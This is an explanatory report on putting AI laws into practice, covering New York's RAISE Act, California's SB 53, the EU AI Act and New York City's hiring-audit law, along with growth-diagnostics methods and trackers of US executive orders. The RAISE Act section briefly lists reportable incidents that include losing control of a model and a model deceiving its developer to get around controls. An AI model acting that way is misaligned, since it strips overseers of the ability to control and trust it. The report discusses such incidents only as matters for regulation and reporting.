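# Implementing national AI policy and collecting data on AI use

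## From an AI law on paper to changed practice

Policy implementation is everything people do between the adoption of a law or order and the change in conduct its makers wanted. Governments now have several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) to implement. New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws in 2025 on the companies that train the largest AI models. Under each law, officials have to find staff, write rules, work out which firms the law covers, and learn what those firms are doing with AI. The last task is hard because nobody has to register most AI systems before using them.

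One view is that a lack of the staff, procedures and data needed to carry out existing laws now holds AI policy back more than missing laws or a lack of political will. Judging that claim first requires understanding what has to happen between a law's passage and its effect.

### One provision, step by step

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to a state office within 72 hours. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The duty takes up one sentence of the statute, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. For that sentence to have any effect, somebody has to name an authority, fund and staff it, make the duty precise enough to check, find out who the developers are, receive the reports,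 inspect, correct breaches, and later review whether the effort was worthwhile.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of the bill made the state's Attorney General the authority. The final version gives that role to DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The department funds the office by dividing the cost of administering the Act among the large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's otherwise similar law, SB 53, has no such charge in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

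Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 but did not announce DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, until 21 September, a little over three months before the law's start date. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that other people in the department were already working on the Act and that more full-time staff would follow.

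Then the duty itself. What counts as a critical safety incident? The Act has four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, where the risk must be one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
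- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, so an official can more or less tell whether one has happened. Only the fourth could give early warning, but two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether it has happened. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm DWT, quotes Hochul's signing memorandum, in which she complained that the first version of the bill as a whole imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final text defines the reporting deadline more tightly. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable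 belief that one did, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own determination. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when discovery took place.

Officials can make a duty more precise, and so easier to check, after the law has passed. Large developers must also send New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Act requires these every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The department's guidance now sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

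Next the office has to know who the developers are. Outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into a model, so New York relies on companies to identify themselves. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026 according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office must publish a list of those that have filed, but a reader cannot tell whether a large company missing from it has broken the law or falls below a threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but need not register, so the office will have no list of them. California's legislature seems to have recognised that outsiders struggle to check who is covered. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to aim for ones that people other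 than the developer can verify.

The portal also receives the reports themselves. The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It can share them with other agencies, but they are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will see only what the office chooses to release in aggregate.

The Act is weak on inspection. A registered developer must name three contacts to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act does not expressly allow the office to demand internal records, enter premises or test a model. The department may be able to use powers from the financial-services statutes, but the Act does not settle whether it can. Without such powers, the office will learn of incidents that developers keep to themselves mainly from employees, users or journalists. A new research centre at Binghamton University is to help DIGIT review companies'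 safety frameworks, which is useful but does not amount to a right of inspection.

California legislators removed independent audits, due to start in 2030, and other provisions from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois kept audits in its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Anyone assessing what holds policy back could therefore mistake a missing inspection for weak implementation when it is the result of a political bargain.

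If the office finds a breach, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That clause covers only *large* frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the Act but faces no stated penalty. The office itself can levy $1,000 a day for failure to register, after notice and a hearing, though a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would do this, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with aggregated information on incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act.

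A whole statute requires many more of these steps. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 tasks that the EU's law gives to member states alone: 18 to set up governance, 7 on further legislation, 55 categories of enforcement activity and 8 for later evaluation. The steps also do not always come in a sensible order. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025, but member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities and set the penalties, so for six months no authority had to enforce the bans.

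### Compliance, enforcement and results

Implementation covers all of the steps above. Compliance is narrower and concerns what the regulated party does. For example, a developer complies if it submits a report with the required contents within 72 hours. Enforcement is what the authority does to detect breaches and stop them, whether by a letter, a fine or a lawsuit. A company may comply with a law that nobody enforces, for example to protect its reputation. Breaches may also be widespread even though the authority has its staff, forms and rules in place, because it never checks for them.

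Outputs also differ from outcomes. An output is something the process produces, such as a portal, an incident report or a published audit. An outcome is the change the law was meant to bring about, such as fewer people harmed, or a stolen model contained sooner because the state heard of the theft within three days.

Employers in New York City could all comply with Local Law 144 without hiring becoming any less biased. The law requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The audit includes impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of one sex or ethnic group with how often it selects people in the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. If the audit finds a large disparity, the law does not require the employer to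 do anything about it, according to the city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a separate commission handles complaints under the city's anti-discrimination law.

Outputs can also make a law look more effective than it was. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both open with a legislative finding that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. It would be better evidence if a company published its first framework, or reversed a release decision because its framework, which it now has a legal duty to follow, required it to.

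### Where data on AI use comes in

Deployment here means any use of an AI system, whether by the public, a firm, a government body or the developer itself. The two state laws define "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to third parties, and deal with internal use separately. Officials need data on deployment at three points in the sequence, not only once the law is running.

Regulators first need data to find out whom the law covers. This is a modest problem for the RAISE Act, since its thresholds are computation and revenue and only a few companies come near them, although the model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It is the main problem for Local Law 144, which covers any employer that uses a certain kind of software to assess candidates for jobs in the city but does not require employers to register that use. The department's guidance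 invites complaints that give the job, the name and type of the tool, and the notice that the candidate received. Applicants who received no notice will often not know that a tool was used, so complaints are least likely to identify the employers who ignore the law most completely.

An authority with a dozen inspectors also needs data to decide where to send them. Without some idea of which systems are widely used, and in which hospitals, banks or welfare offices, it will tend to follow complaints and headlines, which may not reflect where the harm is.

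Officials also need data on how much AI models are used to tell whether the law works. Suppose a state receives ten incident reports one year and twenty the next. The rate of incidents doubled if use of the models stayed flat, but fell by a third if use tripled. New York's Act does not require developers to report the amount of use. The transparency report that a frontier developer must publish with each new model covers the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. It does not have to cover how many people use the model or what they use it for. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, so officials could close this gap without new legislation.

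### The laws and orders

Officials are working with texts that differ in whom they bind. The EU AI Act applies to providers, who develop an AI system or place it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. Executive orders are instructions from the US President to federal agencies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order of 23 January 2025 told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a second order, of 11 December 2025, told them to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Federal officials who carry out the December order will therefore be trying to stop state officials from carrying out laws like New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could avoid some of this conflict, because both let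 the state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

The EU's dates have moved. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. As of late November 2026 the position was this:

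| Law or order | What it demands, and of whom | From when | Who enforces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses; duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems and for providers of general-purpose models | Bans: February 2025. General-purpose models: August 2025. High-risk systems: December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities for AI systems; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | Zenner |
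| US executive orders of 2025 | Federal agencies: remove barriers to AI development; challenge state AI laws | 23 January and 11 December 2025 | The President, through his authority over agencies | Alston & Bird; DWT |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | AGORA; Alston & Bird |
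| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also register and pay for the office | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT; Attorney General | New York State Senate |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies: yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, published summary, notice to candidates | 1 January 2023, with enforcement from 5 July 2023 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |

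### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The EU's arrangement is the most complicated of these, because the Act splits enforcement between Brussels and the member states. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls it a hybrid model. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole responsibility for supervising the rules on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Mistral Large 3, which can do many tasks and serve as components in other products. National authorities supervise AI systems, the products that people use.

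Suppose a French company builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of GPT-5. The AI Office is responsible for checking that OpenAI meets its duties as the model's provider, and a French authority is responsible for checking that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The French inspectors may trace a fault in the tool to the model, which is outside their remit.

Each country needs at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent organisations, called notified bodies, that assess high-risk systems before they reach the market, where the Act requires an outside check. Once systems are on the market, a market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. One such authority also serves as the country's single point of contact. Governments can choose which public bodies take on these roles. In 2024, Zenner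 gave the example of Germany, which had picked its national accreditation body for the first role and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy among other things, for the second. Finance and law enforcement can have separate supervisors.

The bodies meant to coordinate enforcement mostly advise. The European AI Board, with one representative per member state, coordinates and offers guidance, and a scientific panel advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. Marcelin cites researchers who expect this decentralised design to lead to uneven enforcement. The early signs support them, as only eight of 27 countries were on the Commission's list of contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The Commission's response, in the November 2025 proposal that led to the amending law, was to move more of the work to Brussels. The AI Office would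 supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as any system whose provider also made the underlying model. Under that plan, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's own products, while the French authority would still supervise the French company's tool.

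## Finding out which step holds a policy back

The Commission's plan to move more of the AI Act's enforcement to Brussels will help only if weak national authorities are what holds the Act back. People who think that AI policy in general suffers from poor implementation are making a similar bet on a larger scale. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments have already passed AI laws that would reduce harm if people followed them.
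2. Poor execution and missing information limit the effect of these laws more than anything else does.
3. Officials, funders and researchers put less effort into execution and information than into drafting laws.

Therefore, extra effort on execution and information will achieve more than the same effort on new laws.

The conclusion also depends on how hard each option is. Even if all three premises are true, drafting could still be the better use of effort if a government finds it harder to hire twenty good engineers on civil-service pay than to amend a definition. But most of the dispute is about what limits the effect of the laws, and economists have a test for that kind of question.

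### When a constraint binds

The test comes from work on poor countries. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, wanted to know why some countries grew slowly even after carrying out most of the reforms that economists recommended. They argued that a long list of reforms wastes a government's limited political capital, because many items on it have little to do with what is keeping growth down. Some can even do damage while other problems remain. They write the effect of a reform on welfare, u, as

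du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here τⱼ is the size of one distortion, such as a tariff, and λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking it slightly. The sum is the total of the side effects on other distorted activities, where μˢ − μᵖ is the gap between an activity's value to society and its value to the people who carry it out. Nobody can work out most of these side effects in advance, so the economists advise governments to start with the distortion that has the largest λ. This need not be the largest distortion, since abolishing a very high tax on foreign borrowing does little for a country where nobody wants to invest.

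AI laws have side effects of this kind too. If a legislature shortens the deadline for incident reports without paying for anyone to read them, it may only make the serious reports harder to find among trivial ones.

Brazil and El Salvador show how the test works. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a shortage of savings held back Brazil, while El Salvador lacked investments worth making. Brazil was paying heavily for savings. Its real overnight interest rate was over 30% around the time of its 1998–99 currency crisis, and it had borrowed abroad until its debt reached 460% of exports. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they lacked borrowers at home. An economist who only compared the two countries with richer ones might have prescribed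 more saving for both.

Just as El Salvador's low savings did not show that it needed more savings, a staff of only three inspectors at an AI authority does not show that staff shortages hold the law back. If the law covers a dozen firms and all of them comply, three inspectors may be enough.

Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, sets out four signs that a constraint binds, taken from later work by Hausmann and others:

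- its "shadow price" is high, meaning that people would pay a lot for slightly more of the scarce thing;
- the result moves when the constraint tightens or loosens;
- people try to get round it;
- those who need little of the scarce thing do better than those who need a lot.

A wrong diagnosis can cause harm as well as waste money. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a country short of savings that tries to encourage investment by improving conditions for businesses, which mainly raises interest rates. Similarly, a government might give several authorities money to test AI systems when only a handful of people know how to do it. The authorities would bid up those people's pay and get little more testing.

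### Many likely steps, one unlikely result

Political scientists have a cruder model. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a project in Oakland, California. A US federal agency was to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and the company leasing the terminal was to hire minority workers. The agency had the money and there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) reports that they traced the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", above all the number of people whose approval the project needed. They called this the complexity of joint action.

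If a project needs twenty approvals and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one, its chance of getting all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

This argument implies that hardly any federal programmes should succeed, since most need many approvals, but some do. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The model also treats every refusal as final. If officials can ask again after a refusal, with the same 90% chance of approval, each approval becomes 99% likely and the project gets all twenty about 82% of the time.

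Multiplication is still useful for thinking about shares of firms. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of the firms that a law covers know that it covers them, 50% of those firms comply, and 40% of their compliance reduces the harm that worried the legislature. The law achieves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, of what it could. The table shows the effect of adding ten percentage points to one share at a time. Its last column uses a different model, in which the result equals the lowest share.

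| Change | Shares multiplied | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 40% |
| Firms that know: 60% to 70% | 14% | 40% |
| Firms that comply: 50% to 60% | 14.4% | 40% |
| Compliance that reduces harm: 40% to 50% | 15% | 50% |

If the shares multiply, raising the lowest one is only slightly better than raising another, so the cost of raising each share matters more than which one is lowest. For example, if a letter to every firm in a trade register raised awareness from 60% to 90%, the law would achieve 18% instead of 12%, and the letter would probably cost much less than redesigning the duty.

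Because the steps multiply together, partly improving two of them can also achieve more than fully fixing one. Lippolis reports an objection by the economist Rodriguez, who asked why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. In the example, making all compliance effective would require a 60-point improvement and raise the result to 30%. Halving both the shortfall in effectiveness and the shortfall in compliance would require 55 points of improvement in total and raise the result to 31.5%.

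When a policy has a weakest link, improving any other step achieves nothing. A queue works this way. If an office receives 100 incident reports a month, and its analysts can read 60 and its lawyers can pursue 10, hiring more analysts would still leave it with ten cases. Once the office has hired enough lawyers, though, the number of reports its analysts can read becomes the limit. Hausmann and colleagues saw something similar in the Dominican Republic, which grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions led to a banking crisis.

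"Binding constraint" is strictly correct for a queue. For a chain of middling shares it is an exaggeration, but it is accurate when one share is close to zero. If only 2% of compliance reduced harm, the law in the example would achieve 0.6%. Raising awareness by ten percentage points would bring that to 0.7%, while raising effectiveness by ten points would bring it to 3.6%.

### Whether the laws exist

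American state legislators have passed many AI laws. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that 38 states enacted roughly 100 more in 2025.

These laws may not all put duties on companies. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills into three themes and found that 38.6% of those on "responsible governance" had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and a still lower share of those protecting individuals. They suspect that the governance bills did well because they were mostly routine institution-building, concerned with how governments run their own operations. A state could pass several such bills without requiring anything of AI developers.

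The most systematic study of a bottleneck in AI policy, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues, at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026), places it in the legislature. It covers 1,419 AI bills from all 50 US states between 2017 and 2026. The yearly number of bills grew more than 35-fold, but most never reached a vote of the full chamber. Because a bill can fail for different reasons at each stage, a two-stage "hurdle" model estimates whether a bill gets a floor vote and, separately, whether a bill that gets one becomes law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across parties was decisive for whether a bill became law. States were enacting AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

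*From Proposals to Enactment*, an earlier study by three members of the same team (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin), found 150 AI bills in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Of these, 89 had stalled in committee and three had passed, none of them on AI safety. The study puts the share of AI bills that reached a final decision at 4.23%, although its own counts (three passed, one declined) give 2.7%. Both figures are below the 6.25% it reports for all bills.

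These studies weaken the broad claim that legislating is no longer the hard part, but strictly they don't refute the claim about implementation. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) dates the start of implementation from when legislators have passed a law and committed the funds, and quotes Pressman and Wildavsky: "You can't finish what you haven't started." Someone could accept every result in both studies and still hold that execution limits the laws that do pass.

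They are also weaker evidence of a shortage of laws than they seem. Legislators introduce many overlapping bills, and a state needs to pass only one good one. Leaders may also send bills they dislike to unfriendly committees, in which case the referral reflects opposition that would have stopped the bill anyway. The pattern is also partly American. *Why fragmented parliaments stop passing legislation* (2026) reports that Germany passes roughly 90% of the bills its government introduces. The EU's difficulties with its AI Act came after the law passed.

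The test can be applied to North Carolina's legislature. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) follows House Bill 934, an AI bill with enforcement provisions. One committee reported favourably on it in April 2025 and a second did so in May, but a third has held it since without voting it down. Meanwhile, a participant who did not expect legislators to act described getting an AI Leadership Council by executive order instead. Getting round the legislature in this way is one of the four signs that a constraint binds. Money was also short, since the state was expected under its AI roadmap to "realign its existing funding".

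### Other things that could hold AI policy back

Many countries have no binding law on the most capable models, and better execution can't make up for a missing law. VCU's Wilder School describes binding AI rules as still uncommon worldwide. In the United States, the main federal initiative was a 2023 executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025. A draft federal bill with duties for developers earning more than $500 million ran into a dispute over whether it should override state laws, which one Republican congressman called a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The California and New York laws reach some of the same companies, so Americans in other states may get part of the benefit.

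Political will is harder to judge because the public and politicians differ. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. Yet California's SB 813, which provides for state-approved bodies to evaluate AI, does not require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the bills that followed it dropped liability for developers and focused on transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes AI as fairly bipartisan from 2017 to 2022 and less so since.

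Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, tried to separate will from capacity by comparing states that introduced many AI bills in 2025 with states that introduced few. They found a material barrier in older and poorer states and an ideological one in conservative states. For bills protecting individuals, they judged political will the main factor and money a secondary one. That is evidence against the second premise, but it concerns only the introduction of bills. Enforcing a law costs a state far more, so capacity could easily matter more at that stage.

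Will and capacity are also hard to tell apart. Legislators decide how many people an authority can hire, so unfilled posts that look like a lack of capacity may come from a lack of will. Lippolis reports a complaint by the economists Aghion and Durlauf that growth diagnostics cannot handle cases where both supply and demand are missing. A government that has no inspectors and does not want any is such a case, and a training programme for inspectors would change little there.

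A badly drafted policy can fail even when it is carried out well. In New York City, for example, hiring more inspectors would not oblige employers to act on a bad result in a bias audit. In the worked example, this kind of failure appears as a low third share. To fix it, the legislature has to amend the law.

Immature methods for testing AI are a separate problem from a shortage of skilled staff, though the two can look alike from outside. If experts disagree about how to measure whether a model deceives its developer, an authority cannot write a standard that inspectors can check, however many people it employs, so research would help more than recruitment. Standards bodies do part of that research, so some of it may still count as implementation, depending on how the term is defined.

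The rival explanations make it unlikely that "AI policy lacks implementation" is true in general, though it may still hold in some places. Rodrik contrasts diagnosis with the older habit of finding one big idea, such as too little credit or too much government, and prescribing the same fix for every country. The claim about implementation can easily become another such idea. It is plausible for the EU AI Act, where the law exists and many authorities were late, but implausible for a country with no law.

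### What would show neglect

The evidence that people neglect execution is mostly that there are many bills but little enforcement. The claim that there are many bills is shaky because the count depends on how loosely one defines an AI bill. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa count more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, while the Brookings Institution's tracker, which Denford and colleagues used, has under 400. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* argues that the larger figure does not hold up under analysis.

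Nobody seems to have published a total for what the states spend on enforcing their AI laws. Even with that total, comparing it with the number of bills would be awkward, because a legislator can draft a bill in an afternoon, while an inspector draws a salary every year. A hundred bills and ten inspectors might reflect more spending on enforcement than on drafting.

A fairer measure would take one law at a time and compare the money legislators provided for enforcing it with the enforcing authority's own estimate of what it needs. New York at least charges developers for its new office, while North Carolina's plan to rely on existing funds looks more like neglect, but two states are a small sample. Low spending alone also would not show that more spending would help, since governments sometimes neglect things because they don't work. Of the premises, this one currently has the least evidence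 for or against it.

### Signs an official could look for

An official responsible for a particular law does not need to settle these questions in general. The table applies the four signs to each step that might be holding a policy back.

| Possible constraint | What an official would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No applicable law | The authority turns away serious complaints because nobody had a duty to act differently | Another law already forbids the conduct |
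| Weak political will | Ministers refuse the staff the authority asks for, or discourage it from using powers it has | Budgets rise on request and enforcement stays flat |
| Bad drafting | Firms comply and the harm continues | Harm falls at the firms that comply |
| Immature testing methods | Skilled testers reach different verdicts on the same system | Testers agree, but there are too few of them |
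| Too few staff | Backlogs grow, and the authority borrows people or pays high fees to contractors | Posts are empty but there is no backlog |
| Missing information | The authority cannot list the firms the law covers, and learns of breaches from the press | Inspectors know where the breaches are and lack time to visit |

Comparing duties within the same law is especially useful because the political climate is the same for all of them. If firms publish the required documents, which anyone can look up, but ignore duties that only an inspector could check, the problem is probably weak inspection. If they ignore both, the cause may be ignorance of the law or contempt for it.

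These signs will not always show which step is holding a policy back. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, looks back on more than a decade of growth diagnostics and reports that it can be difficult to disprove that finance is the constraint, since every business needs finance for something. Lack of state capacity is similarly hard to rule out, because more and better staff would have made any failure by an authority less likely, so it can nearly always be offered as an explanation. Rodrik's rule that a constant cannot explain a change helps in some cases. If an authority's staff stayed the same while compliance collapsed, the official should ask what else happened that year.

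The other way to find out is to loosen one constraint slightly and see what changes. An authority that suspects firms don't know about a law could write to a random half of the firms on a trade register, then count how many in each half file the required documents. If the two halves file at the same rate, the authority can look elsewhere for the problem.

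## Listing a policy's duties and checking whether each was done

Officials need a list of a law's duties before they can compare them or find the one holding up the rest. An implementation tracker provides this list as a table, with a row for each duty and columns for who must do it, by when, and whether they have. A few researchers with a spreadsheet can track a whole executive order. A group from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) has done this for several US orders on AI.

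### Building the table

The first step is to search the text for verbs such as "shall" and "must" and give each action by each body its own row. If a row holds two actions and only one is finished, no single grade is right. Zenner's count of 88 tasks for member states under the EU AI Act came from this kind of reading. Companies' duties need a separate table, because hundreds of firms may owe the same duty every year and the useful figure is the share that comply.

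Careful readers will divide the same policy into duties differently. Stanford researchers found 150 requirements in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, while Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said only that it contained over 100. The percentage of duties completed depends on how the reader divides the text. A government could raise its score by splitting each easy duty into several rows, so whoever builds the table should decide on the rows before grading any of them.

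Each row then needs an owner. In its 2022 plan for the responsible use of AI, the Department of Defense named a lead office for each strand of work but noted that many strands needed input from the whole department. A lead office can truthfully report that it did its part but others didn't do theirs, so it helps to give every contributing body a row too.

Orders often set deadlines as a number of days after signature, which the tracker should convert to dates. Some duties have no deadline. The White House's first progress report on the 2023 order covered 31 requirements, and ten of them had no deadline or one that had not yet passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). The tracker should mark such duties as not yet due, or the government will seem to be failing at things it did not have to finish yet.

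It helps to fill in the evidence column before looking at what the government has published. Someone who has already decided that a new task force counts only once it has members and has met will not be satisfied by a press release announcing it.

The last column is the grade. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* defines three:

- "implemented" means that there is enough public evidence of full implementation, apart from the White House's own fact sheets;
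- "in progress" means that the work is only partly complete, that its extent is unclear, or that the duty calls for continuing action;
- "not verifiably implemented" means that the researchers found no conclusive public evidence of full implementation.

The middle grade is the loosest of these, since it covers half-finished work, work that outsiders can't judge, and ongoing duties. It would be better to give ongoing duties their own grade.

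### One duty worked through

Section 5.1(a) of the 2023 order gave the government 90 days to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. It contains two duties, so it takes two rows. The evidence entries below are suggestions.

| Column | First duty | Second duty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Speed up visa processing | Keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts |
| Owner | State Department, for appointments | State Department |
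| Deadline | 28 January 2024 | The same date, then continuing |
| Evidence | A working programme that the department itself has announced | Monthly numbers of appointments and waiting times, before and after the order |
| Grade in February 2024 | Done | In progress |

The State Department had started a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States. Stanford's researchers judged that this met the first duty but did not fully meet the second, so they graded the whole requirement as in progress. Listing the duties in two separate rows shows that the department finished one of them.

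The second row may never reach "done" because the order did not specify how many appointments would be "sufficient", and the duty to keep them available has no end date. The department could have solved the first problem by publishing a target waiting time. The second problem requires grading the duty again at regular intervals.

### What the Stanford researchers found

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a December 2022 white paper, lists 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The Stanford group could verify fewer than 40% as implemented. They also searched the websites and publications of more than 200 agencies for two kinds of document that the orders required: lists of AI uses and plans identifying each agency's powers to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes the results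 as "sobering" and implementation as "weak and inconsistent".

Implementation of the 2023 order went better. The White House claimed at both 90 and 180 days that agencies had completed every requirement then due, and the researchers checked each claim. The 180-day column includes the duties from the 90-day column.

| | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed as complete | 21 | 69 |
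| Confirmed as fully done | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| In progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| Not verifiable | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

Across all 150 requirements, including those not yet due, agencies had finished 54 by the 180-day mark and had another 25 in progress.

The same list of duties can produce very different completion rates. At 90 days, the White House reported 100%. Stanford's researchers reported 90% when they counted work in progress, but only 52% when they counted just the work they could confirm as finished. At 180 days, the rate that included work in progress had slipped to 87%, although the share of finished work had risen a lot.

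The researchers think agencies did better than in 2022 partly because the 2023 order defined its tasks more clearly and gave them owners, timelines and reporting requirements. They also credit outside pressure. After their 2022 paper and the press coverage around it, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. The White House began to publish fact sheets, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, listed its duties and deadlines on a single web page.

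This explanation is plausible, but the researchers were partly judging the effect of their own work. Another, simpler explanation is that the 2022 paper checked how the Biden administration was carrying out orders President Trump had signed, whereas in 2024 officials were carrying out their own president's order, a few months after he signed it.

A follow-up, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), compares two similar duties. Only 12% of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the plans it required, but 86% of large agencies published a compliance plan, or a statement on whether they used AI, under a 2024 memo from the White House budget office. Part of the gap arises because the second figure covers only 35 large agencies, which have more staff for paperwork. The government has since revoked both the memo and the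 2023 order, which ended any duties still open.

### When nobody outside can tell

A grade of "not verifiable" means that the public record doesn't show whether a duty was done, so the government may still have done it. The Department of Homeland Security published little about agencies' assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Stanford's researchers accepted that the department had reasons for this, since even a list of agencies that had not finished could reveal which were unprepared.

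Other gaps were harder to excuse. The Department of Transportation had supposedly set up a working group across different modes of transport, but the researchers found no evidence of it beyond the White House fact sheet. There is little reason to keep such a group secret, but the department may have neglected its website, as some agencies had not updated their AI pages in years.

A tracker can show this uncertainty as a range. Of the 69 requirements due by 180 days, agencies had finished at least 49. If they had also finished all nine unverifiable ones, the total would be 58, so the completion rate was between 71% and 84%, assuming the work graded as in progress was unfinished. A range this narrow hardly changes the overall assessment, but a wide one means someone with better access needs to check the unverifiable requirements.

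### When the work is finished but nothing has changed

The grade "implemented" has a different weakness, because a duty to produce a document is met as soon as the document appears. The 2024 memo required agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer, and 94% of the large agencies had publicly named one by October 2024. But across all the agencies that had named one, 89% of the officers already had another main job. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 60% reported developing guidance on generative AI, and only 21% explained how they would put safeguards into practice. A tracker that checked only for an officer and a plan would have marked both duties "implemented" at nearly all the large agencies.

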